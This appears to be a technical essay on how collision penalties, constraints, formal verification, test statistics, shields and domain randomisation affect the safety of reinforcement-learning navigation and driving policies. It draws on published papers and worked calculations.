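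Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, in which the robot carries on from where it is after its first collision and only a second collision ends the run. It reached each of three target success rates with at least 36.7% fewer training steps than a robot that restarted after every collision. In an unfamiliar layout, its final success rate was 80%, compared with 74% for the robot that restarted. But when they allowed 50 collisions per run, the robot did worse than the one that restarted throughout training. A stuck robot keeps pushing against the same obstacle, and in a version with a filter for repeated collisions, 94% of the collisions were near-duplicates. The number of collisions in the memory therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much the network can learn from them.

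Developers can also collect the failures of a finished policy and retrain it on them. The first version of *DevGRU* (2026), a camera-based navigation system, trained only on collision-free data. A human operator recorded its collisions, and the developers worked out a safe path for each case and retrained the system with about 10,000 of these samples added. This targets the policy's weaknesses, but it takes human effort, and the retrained policy may fail in new ways.

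Driving researchers increasingly use programs to generate dangerous scenes. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains the driving policy against an adversary that can interfere only a limited number of times and learns to save its interference for critical moments. *CurricuVLM* (2025) uses a vision-language model to help choose scenes that match the driving policy's current weaknesses. Its comparison included three constrained reinforcement learning methods trained on regular traffic, all of which did badly on dangerous scenes. None reached 8.5% on the paper's measure of how often a policy learns to handle scenes that it had failed. An algorithm can learn little from a limit on collisions if its training contains hardly any situations that lead to them.

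Training on generated dangerous scenes without importance weights has the same effect as raising the collision penalty. If the door opens on one run in 10 and every run counts equally, the average for the passage falls to −1,488, as it would if doors opened at their natural rate and the collision penalty were 1.5 million. Such training can therefore make a policy more cautious as well as better informed, and a lower collision rate afterwards may be due to either.

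## What a collision cost trades against speed

A collision penalty is large or small only relative to the other rewards. The algorithm adds them all together, so the penalty determines how much progress, measured in driving time, offsets the harm of one collision.

Choi and colleagues do not work out an exchange rate for their collision penalty of 10, but their results allow a rough calculation. With a narrow field of view, their risk-neutral policy earned an average of 476.7 over a run of 1,000 steps, or about 0.48 per step. A collision therefore cost as much as

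$$\frac{10}{0.48} \approx 21 \text{ steps}$$

which is about three seconds of driving. Collisions did not end the run, so the robot lost little else apart from the progress it missed while touching the obstacle. This policy collided 1.76 times per run on average, and all those collisions together took less than 4% off its return.

The exchange rate determines which precautions raise the average return. Suppose the robot could slow down before a doorway and lose one second. At three seconds per collision, slowing down raises the average return only if it prevents a collision more than one time in three. Stopping for a person standing in the doorway meets that condition, but slowing down in case somebody comes through does not, so a cost this low teaches a policy to avoid only probable collisions. A developer who wanted the robot to give up a second to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision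 would need to set the cost at about 34,000.

The estimate is crude because it averages over open corridors and tight corners. Where the robot moves slowly and earns only 0.2 per step, the collision penalty equals about seven seconds of reward. Even the heaviest penalty in Choi and colleagues' comparison, twice the standard one, equals only about six seconds of reward at normal speed.

### Scoring published driving rewards

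Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar test to published driving rewards. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten closely, asking the researchers for details missing from the papers. For each reward, they estimated the return when the car reaches its destination, when it crashes halfway there, and when it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car to the crash.

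One of the ten rewards could not be scored because collisions seemed impossible in its simulator. Seven of the other nine gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked.

The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a popular driving simulator, scored a crash higher than staying parked. It added 1 for every metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway and ended up outside its lane scored 501, a parked car scored 0, and a successful car scored 1,003. Another reward penalised driving below the desired speed so heavily that staying parked returned about −3,700, compared with 175 for the crash.

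For the two rewards that ranked the drives correctly, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. They used the continuity condition of expected utility theory to find the mixture of success and crash that is exactly as good as staying parked. If p is the share of successful drives in that mixture, then

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

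where G is the return of each drive. Solving for the number of successful drives per crash gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The top of the fraction is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the bottom is what a success gains. Each crash also includes half a route driven before the impact, so the distance per collision at this indifference point is

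$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length}$$

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It subtracted 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for getting across. The return was 0.8 for a success, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash, so crossing and staying parked had the same expected return at about five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is equivalent to one collision every 0.11 km.

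The stricter reward belonged to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It subtracted 0.1 per step and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. At the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second, a collision cost about 2,300. But a parked car lost 120 by the time limit, and a successful one only 31, so each success gained 89 over staying parked. About 25 successes made up for one crash. On routes of 40 metres, that is 1.02 km per collision. (The appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the final figure matches a return of about −2,340.)

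For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated from crash statistics how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per collision. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as these drivers and have the same expected return as one that leaves the car parked.

To calculate these figures, Knox and colleagues guessed some of the route lengths and left out discounting, although nearly all the papers trained with it. They also acknowledged that one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The figures depend on the assumed speed of the crash too. If every LeTS-Drive crash happened at 10 metres per second, the indifference point would be about 45 km per collision, which is much stricter but still far short of the roughly 2,000 km per collision that drunk teenagers manage.

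### Rewards since then

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same practice three years later. Many rewards still had a fixed, hand-set collision penalty regardless of severity, and most simply added safety, progress and comfort together. The only method they found for checking a reward was Knox and colleagues' set of manual tests.

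Some of this checking can be automated. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the reward as a small state machine with a fixed order of priorities: safety, then progress, then comfort. Before training starts, a program searches a model of the vehicle for cases that break this order, such as when other rewards make up for a loss of safety, so that the developer can correct the reward.

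In reward functions from 2025 and 2026, what happens after a collision often matters more than the penalty. If a collision ends the run, the policy also loses the reward it would have earned later. In Choi and colleagues' set-up, a steady reward of 0.48 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 adds up to about 48. Ending the run would therefore have raised the loss from a collision from 10 to about 58, equal to the reward from about 17 seconds of driving.

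*Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this effect alone. It has no collision penalty, because the developers wanted to keep the car from avoiding obstacles excessively. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides stays where it is for the rest of the run and becomes an obstacle for the others. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second stretches. A collision or a clear departure from the road replaces the whole stretch's reward with −5, and nothing afterwards counts. Wang and colleagues let their robot carry on after its first collision but store the collision as if the run had ended there, so the critic learns from the penalty without later rewards offsetting it.

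Three recent reward functions are simple enough for a rough version of Knox and colleagues' test. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 100 for completing a route, and a collision subtracts 1 and ends the run. A car that crashes halfway scores 49, while a parked car scores 0. A car that would otherwise have finished loses 91 by crashing after a tenth of the route, but only 6 by crashing when a twentieth remains. Jaeger and colleagues correctly point out that a drive without any infraction gets the highest reward, but a policy that can't yet drive perfectly still has to trade progress against the risk of a crash.

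*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) sets the reward to the fraction of the route completed if there is no collision, and to −1 if there is one. A crash therefore scores less than staying parked, which scores 0, but one completed route, which scores 1, offsets one crash.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive among one another. A car receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint, or about every five seconds. The penalty for a collision is up to 1 + 0.1v, where v is the car's speed. At 10 metres per second, the maximum penalty is 2, which cancels the reward from eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. Ignoring some very small terms, a policy that drove at that speed and received the maximum penalty every 400 metres would get the same total reward as a parked car.

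| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Successes that make up for one crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None needed |
| Intersection crossing (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | about −2,340 | −120 | −31 | 25 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 49 | 0 | 100 | None needed |
| *CorrectionPlanner* | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sisask and colleagues, eight waypoints | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

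By this test, rewards have not become stricter. But the test shows the crash rates at which driving would still be worthwhile under the reward, and a trained policy may crash far less often. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of Gigaflow, a self-play system that they report drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner et al., in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, put the interval at 17.5 years of continuous driving.

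The two findings are compatible. When a car ahead brakes, a collision is nearly certain unless the policy brakes too, and braking loses a second or two, so a collision cost of 40 seconds is ample. The cost is too low only when the danger is improbable. If slowing down loses one second, it is worthwhile only when it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 40. Traffic made up of copies of the policy is predictable and probably contains few such dangers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that policies trained by self-play had almost no collisions in traffic that drove as they did, but this did not hold in traffic controlled by a different driving model. Gigaflow's record therefore shows that a low collision cost can be enough in an environment the policy knows well, but not whether it is enough elsewhere.

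### Why developers keep the cost low

A policy that drives badly may learn from a high collision cost that it should not drive. Suppose a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and a crash costs C. If the probability of a crash is p, driving has the higher average only when

$$C < \frac{10\,(1-p)}{p}$$

Early in training, when the policy crashes on half its trips, any collision cost above 10 makes staying parked the better choice. A policy that stops driving then collects no experience to learn from. Jaeger and colleagues set their collision penalty at only 1 for this reason, saying that it must be small enough not to punish the car for starting to drive.

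In *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), simulated robots had to pass one another in a hallway wide enough for only one. With a high collision penalty, a robot kept so far from obstacles that it never entered the hallway. With a low penalty, it collided on purpose, because it lost reward whenever it backed up to let another robot through, and a collision ended these losses. The developers solved this by giving the robot a reward of at least 0.01 for every step it survived.

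The same incentive may explain a result in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trained a robot arm to reach around pillars. When collisions ended the run, the policy without an added safety term ended up colliding every time. The developers describe this as a failure to learn. But the arm lost reward at every step for its distance from the goal, so the policy may have learned to hit a pillar early to limit the loss. The developers instead let the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 per step.

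Developers usually find a workable penalty by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy learned to drive acceptably. This method favours the penalty that gives the best task performance. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), simulated pedestrians reached their destinations most reliably with a collision penalty of about 0.05, and less reliably with a higher or lower one. That optimum does not depend on how many collisions would be acceptable if the pedestrians were real.

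Some developers also penalise standing still. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision. This gets the car moving, but it also brings the penalty for waiting closer to that for a crash.

A car may learn to stay still for reasons unrelated to collisions. Jaeger and colleagues retrained an older system whose reward also included terms for good position and orientation on the road, which a stationary car can have. With larger training batches, the car stayed still on many routes, and the system's score on the CARLA benchmark fell from 34 to 2. Lowering the collision cost would not have removed the incentive to stay still.

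Knox and colleagues accept that a high collision cost can stop a weak policy from driving, but argue that this does not justify a lenient reward. The developer can start from a policy that drives reasonably well, such as one trained to imitate an expert. Alternatively, the collision cost can start low and rise as the policy improves, until it reflects real-world standards. In the example above, a policy that crashes on 1% of trips would keep driving at any collision cost below 990, and one that crashes once in 10,000 trips would do so at any cost below about 100,000. This answers the objection as far as it concerns standing still.

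The other difficulty is that collisions are rare, which matters more as the collision cost rises. At a crash probability of 1% and a cost of 500, the average return is about 5, but the returns of single trips have a standard deviation of about 50, so the algorithm needs some 2,600 trips to estimate the average to within about 1. At a crash probability of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of 50,000, the expected loss from crashes is the same and the average return is again about 5. But because the crashes are rarer and each one costs more, the standard deviation is 500, and the same precision takes 250,000 trips.

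Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a smaller, more frequent penalty for risky driving, such as one applied when the time to a collision at current speeds falls below a threshold. Near misses are more common than crashes, so this gives the algorithm a steadier signal. But the policy then optimises a proxy for safety. Knox and colleagues, for example, mention a reward that penalises changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

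### What a small cost achieved

*The One RING* (Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the clearer measurements of a collision cost's effects. RING is a policy that searches homes for a named object and works on robots of many shapes. It first learned to imitate expert routes that kept away from obstacles, then improved through reinforcement learning in simulation. The reward was 10 for finding the object, plus a reward for getting closer to it, minus 0.01 per step. One version also had 0.1 deducted per collision, equal to the time penalty for ten steps or 1% of the reward for success.

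Both versions were tested on 2,000 randomly generated robot bodies in 2,000 scenes. The small penalty nearly halved the collision rate, from 7.77% to 4.03%, and raised the share of runs without any collision from 46.90% to 60.57%. The success rate fell from 67.62% to 66.33%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results support the view that a policy can be made somewhat safer with little or no loss of performance, even while it remains risk-neutral.

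Even so, about four runs in ten still included a collision. Eftekhar and colleagues did not report results for a larger penalty, so it is unclear how many of these collisions one would have prevented. Some probably had another cause. The policy has only the cameras' view of its surroundings, and Eftekhar and colleagues suggest that many collisions may involve objects that never come into view. A larger penalty can make a robot keep more distance in general, but it can't reveal where those objects are. Giving the policy the exact dimensions of the robot's body did not help either. In a version trained without the collision penalty, the collision rate was 8.0% with this information and 7.77% without it.

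### A cost that adjusts itself

Constrained reinforcement learning spares the developer the choice of an exchange rate. The developer sets a limit d on the average cost per run, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average return that keeps to it:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π without any collision penalty, and C(π) is its expected cost, for example the average number of collisions, usually discounted like the rewards. The most common way to solve this, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit back into a penalty. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise

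$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, C(\pi)$$

so λ acts as the collision cost. After each round of training it adjusts λ according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where η is a small step size. While the robot collides more often than the limit allows, the collision cost rises, and when it collides less often, the cost falls. A developer can probably judge one collision in 1,000 runs more easily than a penalty of 150.

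Suppose the two-route robot, which earns 12 through the passage and 10.5 by the detour, is limited to one collision in 1,000 runs. If it always takes the passage, its 1% collision rate is ten times as high as the limit allows, so λ rises. Once λ passes 150, the robot switches to the detour, the collisions stop, and λ starts to fall again. The best policy within the limit takes the passage on one run in ten, for an average return of 10.65. That policy collides as often as the limit allows and earns only 0.15 more per run than always taking the detour.

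This happens because the limit applies to an average. Ten collisions count the same whether they occur in ten separate runs, in a single run, or all in the one corridor where children play. Severity counts only if the developer builds it into the cost. A constrained policy can therefore collide often in rare situations and still meet the limit, as long as it collides seldom enough in common ones.

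Because collisions are rare, λ is also hard to adjust. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 runs, the policy exactly meets it, and the algorithm updates λ after every 1,000 runs. About nine times out of ten, those runs include no collision and the algorithm lowers λ. When they include one, the observed rate is ten times the limit and the algorithm raises λ sharply. Early in training, the problem is instead that λ rises fastest while the policy is at its worst, whereas Knox and colleagues would raise the weight only as the driving improves.

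To get a more frequent signal, developers often limit something other than collisions. In *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2023) limited a simulated car's speed within half a metre of an obstacle. They compared ordinary proximal policy optimisation with a Lagrangian version that applied this constraint. With the constraint, the car's average minimum clearance rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres and its collision rate fell from 3.75% to 3.5%, but its success rate also fell, from 96.25% to 94.5%. On the remaining 2% of tasks the constrained car neither arrived nor crashed, and they observed that it sometimes stopped abruptly instead of hitting an obstacle. They conclude that the constraint made driving safer without sacrificing performance. The results support a weaker conclusion, since the constraint mainly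 controls speed near obstacles, the collision rate hardly changed and the success rate fell by more.

However the developer defines the cost, the algorithm measures C(π) in the simulator. If the simulated brakes are too strong, λ settles at a value that keeps collisions within the limit only for a robot with brakes that strong. The real robot may exceed the limit, and λ stops changing when training ends. To keep adjusting λ after deployment, the developer would have to count real collisions.

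## Collisions that remain in policies that pass their tests

With a small collision cost, RING still had collisions, but they at least showed up in its test results. A policy is harder to judge if it does well in testing but would still drive into an obstacle in some situation the tests left out.

No set of tests can include every situation, because sensor readings vary continuously. Formal verification covers a whole range of readings at once by searching mathematically for any input, within stated bounds, that makes the network break a stated rule. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 780 navigation policies, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training.

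### Checking 780 small networks

The network that controls their robot, a TurtleBot 3, has nine inputs: seven laser range readings, taken 30 degrees apart and reaching up to a metre, plus the direction and distance of the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 units each and only 483 adjustable parameters. Each of its three outputs corresponds to an action: drive 5 cm forward, turn 30 degrees left or turn 30 degrees right. The robot takes the action with the highest output.

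The reward at each step was

$$r_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001$$

where d is the distance to the target. Reaching the target added 1 and a collision subtracted 1. If d is in metres, a step straight towards the target earned about 0.15, so a collision cost as much as seven such steps. A robot that crashed halfway along a two-metre route would have scored about 2, and a parked one slightly less than 0. This reward would therefore fail the test that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards.

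Amir and colleagues trained the networks with three algorithms: DDQN, a version of the deep Q-network; Reinforce, which adjusts the policy directly from the rewards of completed runs; and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and kept five networks per seed from different stages of training, which gave 260 networks per algorithm.

They then checked whether each network would ever drive into an obstacle that it could have avoided by turning. For an obstacle straight ahead, the query works like this:

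1. The reading straight ahead may take any value from 0.135 to 0.185 metres. The sensor sits in the middle of the robot, so it cannot read less than 0.135. From 0.185 or closer, driving forward leads to a collision within two steps.
2. The other six readings may take any value from 0.2 to 1 metre, which leaves the robot room to turn.
3. The target may lie in any direction, as long as the robot has not practically reached it.
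4. The forbidden result is a higher output for driving forward than for either turn.
5. The verifier, a program called Marabou, searches for an input that meets all these conditions. It either returns one, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

The search is possible because each hidden unit just computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. For any choice of which units output 0, the network is linear, and standard linear programming can find a counterexample or rule one out. The 32 units allow about 4.3 billion such choices, but the input ranges exclude many of them. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is a side reading of at least 0.2 and b is the front reading of at most 0.185. The result is at least 0.215, so this unit never outputs 0, and the verifier can skip every choice in which it does. Queries of this kind usually finished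 within seconds.

Two similar rules cover an obstacle 30 degrees to the left or right, which the robot would also hit if it drove forward. Of the 780 networks, 752 broke at least one of the three rules. The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 networks did so.

| Algorithm | Obstacle ahead | Ahead and left | Ahead and right | At least one rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 248 | 259 | 258 | 260 | 0 |
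| Reinforce | 254 | 255 | 252 | 256 | 4 |
| PPO | 197 | 196 | 207 | 236 | 24 |

If anything, these counts are too low, because Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the output for driving forward exceeded every other output by a clear margin. They chose a margin larger than the gap between the top two outputs in three-quarters of cases during ordinary driving.

A conventional search found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that the verifier had found. It started from the middle of the input range and changed the readings little by little to favour driving forward. It used only that starting point and 40 steps, so a more thorough search would probably have found more, but no search of this kind can prove that a network obeys a rule.

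Three further rules concerned robots that turn on the spot forever. All the DDQN networks, 214 of the PPO networks and 145 of the Reinforce networks could get stuck alternating between left and right turns. Only two networks, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. One would drive towards an obstacle straight ahead from a little over 0.42 metres away. The other never did so from closer than 0.88 metres, which could keep it from reaching a target near a wall.

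More training did not always help. An earlier network obeyed a rule against turning in full circles and a later one from the same seed broke it in 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO.

### From a counterexample to a collision

A counterexample proves that the network would steer the robot into an obstacle if it received certain readings. It doesn't show how often, if ever, the robot would receive those readings.

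Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map can encounter any combination of readings. Someone could put the robot in almost any position, but a policy that keeps half a metre away from walls will rarely get within 18.5 cm of one by itself. It may behave badly at that distance because it was rarely that close in training. The flaw is then harmless among fixed walls, but could matter if a person steps in front of the robot.

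Amir and colleagues ran policies on a real TurtleBot and confirmed that those the verifier had flagged could collide or get stuck. They don't report how many counterexamples they tried or how many they reproduced, so the results show that such failures can happen on a physical robot, but not how often.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, measured how much of the input range is unsafe. They trained a simulated warehouse robot with PPO, using larger networks, with three layers of 64 units, and a reward of 300 for reaching the goal and −100 for a crash. For each of five rules, such as not turning left when an obstacle is close on the left, they estimated the share of inputs on which the network broke the rule. After standard training, the shares ranged from 8.8% to 12.5%, so the unsafe inputs were far from isolated.

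Those percentages are shares of possible inputs, not collision rates. They give equal weight to every combination of readings, including many that no real room would produce, and turning towards a nearby obstacle does not always end in a collision. In the same experiments, networks trained first in easier rooms and then in the full environment broke the rules on 9.4% of inputs on average, compared with 10.4% after standard training, but their collision rate in test runs was 0.8 percentage points higher.

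Amir and colleagues' result is also limited evidence about collision costs. Most of these networks did not learn a very basic rule from a reward that included a collision cost of 1 and produced success rates of 96% or more. But every network was trained with the same cost, so we can't tell how many of the 752 a higher cost would have corrected. Collisions are scarce in training, which could explain some of the failures whatever the cost. The networks were also unusually small. Earlier work on the same robot had used 64 units per layer, and Amir and colleagues cut this to 16 to speed up verification, after finding that the smaller networks were about as accurate.

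### Verifying larger networks

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The networks included aircraft collision-avoidance systems with about 13,000 parameters and an image classifier with 138 million.

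A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The questions about the large image classifier concern small changes to a given picture, whereas a rule for a robot may have to cover most of the readings its sensors can produce. A wider range of inputs lets more units switch between zero and non-zero, so the verifier has more cases to consider. Some networks are hard to verify even for small changes. On a set of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, the winning tool reached the limit of 1,000 seconds on 5% of all questions and on 14% of those about the hardest network. The competing teams also vote on which problems enter the main track, and some proposers simplify their networks first. The 94% therefore can't be used to predict results for a navigation policy that was not designed with verification in mind.

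Extending these checks from single decisions to whole runs is a bigger obstacle. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes tools for checking single decisions as the most mature. Checking whole runs requires a mathematical model of how the surroundings respond to each action, and the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of steps. Amir and colleagues had this problem even with their tiny networks, where about 29% of queries about 12-step circles were still unfinished after 12 hours.

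Policies with a memory, like that of Choi and colleagues' robot, are also difficult to verify because their next action depends on the memory's contents as well as the current readings. The verifier has to know which contents a real run could produce. According to the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, current methods tend to include impossible ones, which leads to false alarms or overcautious conclusions. The survey lists memory-based policies and transformers among the open problems. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) likewise notes that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks without a memory. For most navigation policies in use, developers still have to rely largely on test runs.

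### What a clean test record proves

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues compared test runs with verification. They trained more than 250 policies with PPO to steer a point through a simple two-dimensional map, with a reward of 5 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. The five best policies reached the target on 91% to 97% of runs and none collided in 100 random test runs, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

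A short calculation shows how little 100 clean runs can prove. If a policy collides with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest collision rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

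If a policy completes n test runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the collision rate could be as high as 3%. After 500, it could be 0.6%, or one collision in 167 runs. To show that a policy collides on no more than one run in a million, a developer needs about 3 million runs without a collision. If each run lasted as long as Choi and colleagues' training runs, this would take nearly 14 years of continuous driving. If one collision occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

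When Corsi and colleagues measured the five policies again for another experiment, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are shares of runs, they are compatible with the earlier result, because even the policy with the highest rate had a 54% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision.

The rule's accuracy also depends on how the developer tests. A policy without random variation will repeat the same run if it starts from the same place in the same layout, so repeating a run adds no information. Choosing among many policies by their test results also makes the bound too optimistic. If 250 policies all collided on 4% of runs, about four of them would still complete 100 runs without a collision, and the rule would wrongly put their collision rates below 3%. A developer who selects policies this way needs to test them again on new runs, and must restart the count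 after any retraining. Finally, the bound applies only to the conditions of the test, so three million clean runs in a simulator without glass doors don't limit how often the policy might collide with one.

Importance sampling, as Feng and colleagues used it on highway traffic, can reduce the number of runs about 2,000-fold, but only if the developer knows which situations are dangerous and how often they occur in practice.

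### Overriding the policy

To eliminate the remaining collisions, Corsi and colleagues added a shield, a separate program that checks each action against a set of safety rules and replaces any action that would break one. With the shield, the five policies had no collisions. The shield replaced between 5% and 11% of their actions, and checking every step made each run 31 to 40 times slower to compute.

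Verification can reduce that delay. Before deployment, a sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't, and the verifier checks the ones that look safe. The shield can stay off while the robot's input falls in a region where the verifier has proved every decision safe. On the simple map, the shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and runs took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield.

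On a simulated robot with seven laser readings, the delay was much smaller but the guarantee was weaker. To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier and used only the sampling program. They also point out that the robot cannot detect an obstacle that stands between two laser beams. A shield guarantees only that the robot follows the written rules, so the robot can still hit something its sensors missed.

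### Successful runs that contain collisions

The usual measures can also hide collisions that occur in testing. Many benchmarks score a run by whether the robot reached the goal and how efficiently it got there. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) examined six published systems that follow spoken-style directions such as "go downstairs, turn left" through simulated homes. In the standard version of this task, a robot that drives into a wall slides along it and continues. Across 1,839 runs per system, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs included at least one collision. OmniNav had both the highest success rate and the highest share of successful runs with a collision.

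A collision here means the simulator cut a forward movement short because the robot would have left the free floor area. That includes light contact at low speed, so the figures measure how often the systems touched things, not how much harm they did. The contact still affected performance. When Pham and colleagues switched off sliding, so that a blocked robot stayed where it was, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop for OmniNav, from 67.5% to 31.4%.

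This is only weak evidence about collision costs, because most of the six systems learned mainly by imitating expert routes. ETP-R1 appears to be the only one with a stage of reinforcement learning. It collided in 41.7% of its successful runs, about the same as the 40.2% for ETPNav, an imitation-trained system with a similar design. The benchmark is more useful as a warning that success rates are a poor guide to collisions, however a policy was trained.

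Pham and colleagues also tested whether the scores that a policy gives its options could predict a collision within the next three steps. They looked at how evenly the scores were spread, the gap between the top two, and the score for stopping. They rated each signal by the probability that it ranks a moment just before a collision above a moment without one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The signals based on the policy's scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.67. The free distance ahead, calculated from a depth camera, reached 0.76 to 0.83. A record of places where the robot had already been blocked did better, at 0.86 to 0.98, but it can't predict the first collision in a new place.

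A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because a developer could reverse the signal. For one system, a low score for stopping indicated danger, and reversing the score would give a value of 0.70. For another, the same score was close to useless, so developers would need to calibrate a warning system based on policy scores separately for each policy. None of these scores was meant to measure collision risk. A critic trained with a collision cost does predict the losses from collisions, at least in situations like those in its training, but the benchmark did not test such a critic.

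Pham and colleagues then added a guard that blocks a forward step if the depth camera shows less than 5 cm of clearance, or if the same step has already failed, and turns the robot towards free space. With sliding allowed, the guard removed between 58% and 88% of collision steps in the four systems they tested, while success rates changed by less than one percentage point. With sliding switched off, success rates rose by 6.9 to 29.3 points in five systems because robots no longer got stuck against walls. In these simulated homes, which contained no moving people, most collisions could be avoided with almost no loss in performance.

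## Domain randomisation as an average over simulators

A guard that keeps 5 cm of clearance works only if the robot can stop within 5 cm. Policies trained with collision costs or collision limits have the same weakness, because training fits them to the simulator's brakes, which may differ from the real ones. The usual remedy is domain randomisation.

### The procedure and its objective

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe how developers typically do this:

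1. Build a simulator and adjust it until it roughly matches the real robot.
2. Choose which properties to vary, such as friction, mass or the appearance of objects, and a range for each.
3. At the start of each run, draw a value for every property from its range.
4. Run the policy in the resulting simulator, without including the drawn values in its observations, and update it from the rewards as usual.
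5. Repeat from step 3 until training ends, then install the policy on the real robot.

Let ξ stand for one set of drawn values, μ for the distribution they come from, and J_ξ(π) for the expected return of policy π in the simulator with those values. Training then looks for the policy with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

J_ξ(π) is already an average over chance events within one simulator, and the formula averages it again over simulators. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe averaging over simulators as a risk-neutral attitude towards model uncertainty.

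### One bad simulator in a hundred

Suppose a developer trains across 100 equally likely simulators, 99 with good brakes and one with weak brakes. A fast policy returns 50 wherever the brakes are good, but with weak brakes it overshoots corners and keeps hitting walls, which brings its return down to −100. A slow policy returns 47 in every simulator. The fast policy has the higher average:

$$0.99 \times 50 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 48.5$$

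This choice resembles the one between the passage and the detour, but its consequences differ. In the passage, a 1% collision probability meant about ten collisions in 1,000 runs. Here the real robot's brakes are either good or weak, and they stay the same from run to run. If they are weak, the robot hits walls on every run under the fast policy, and so does every other robot of that model.

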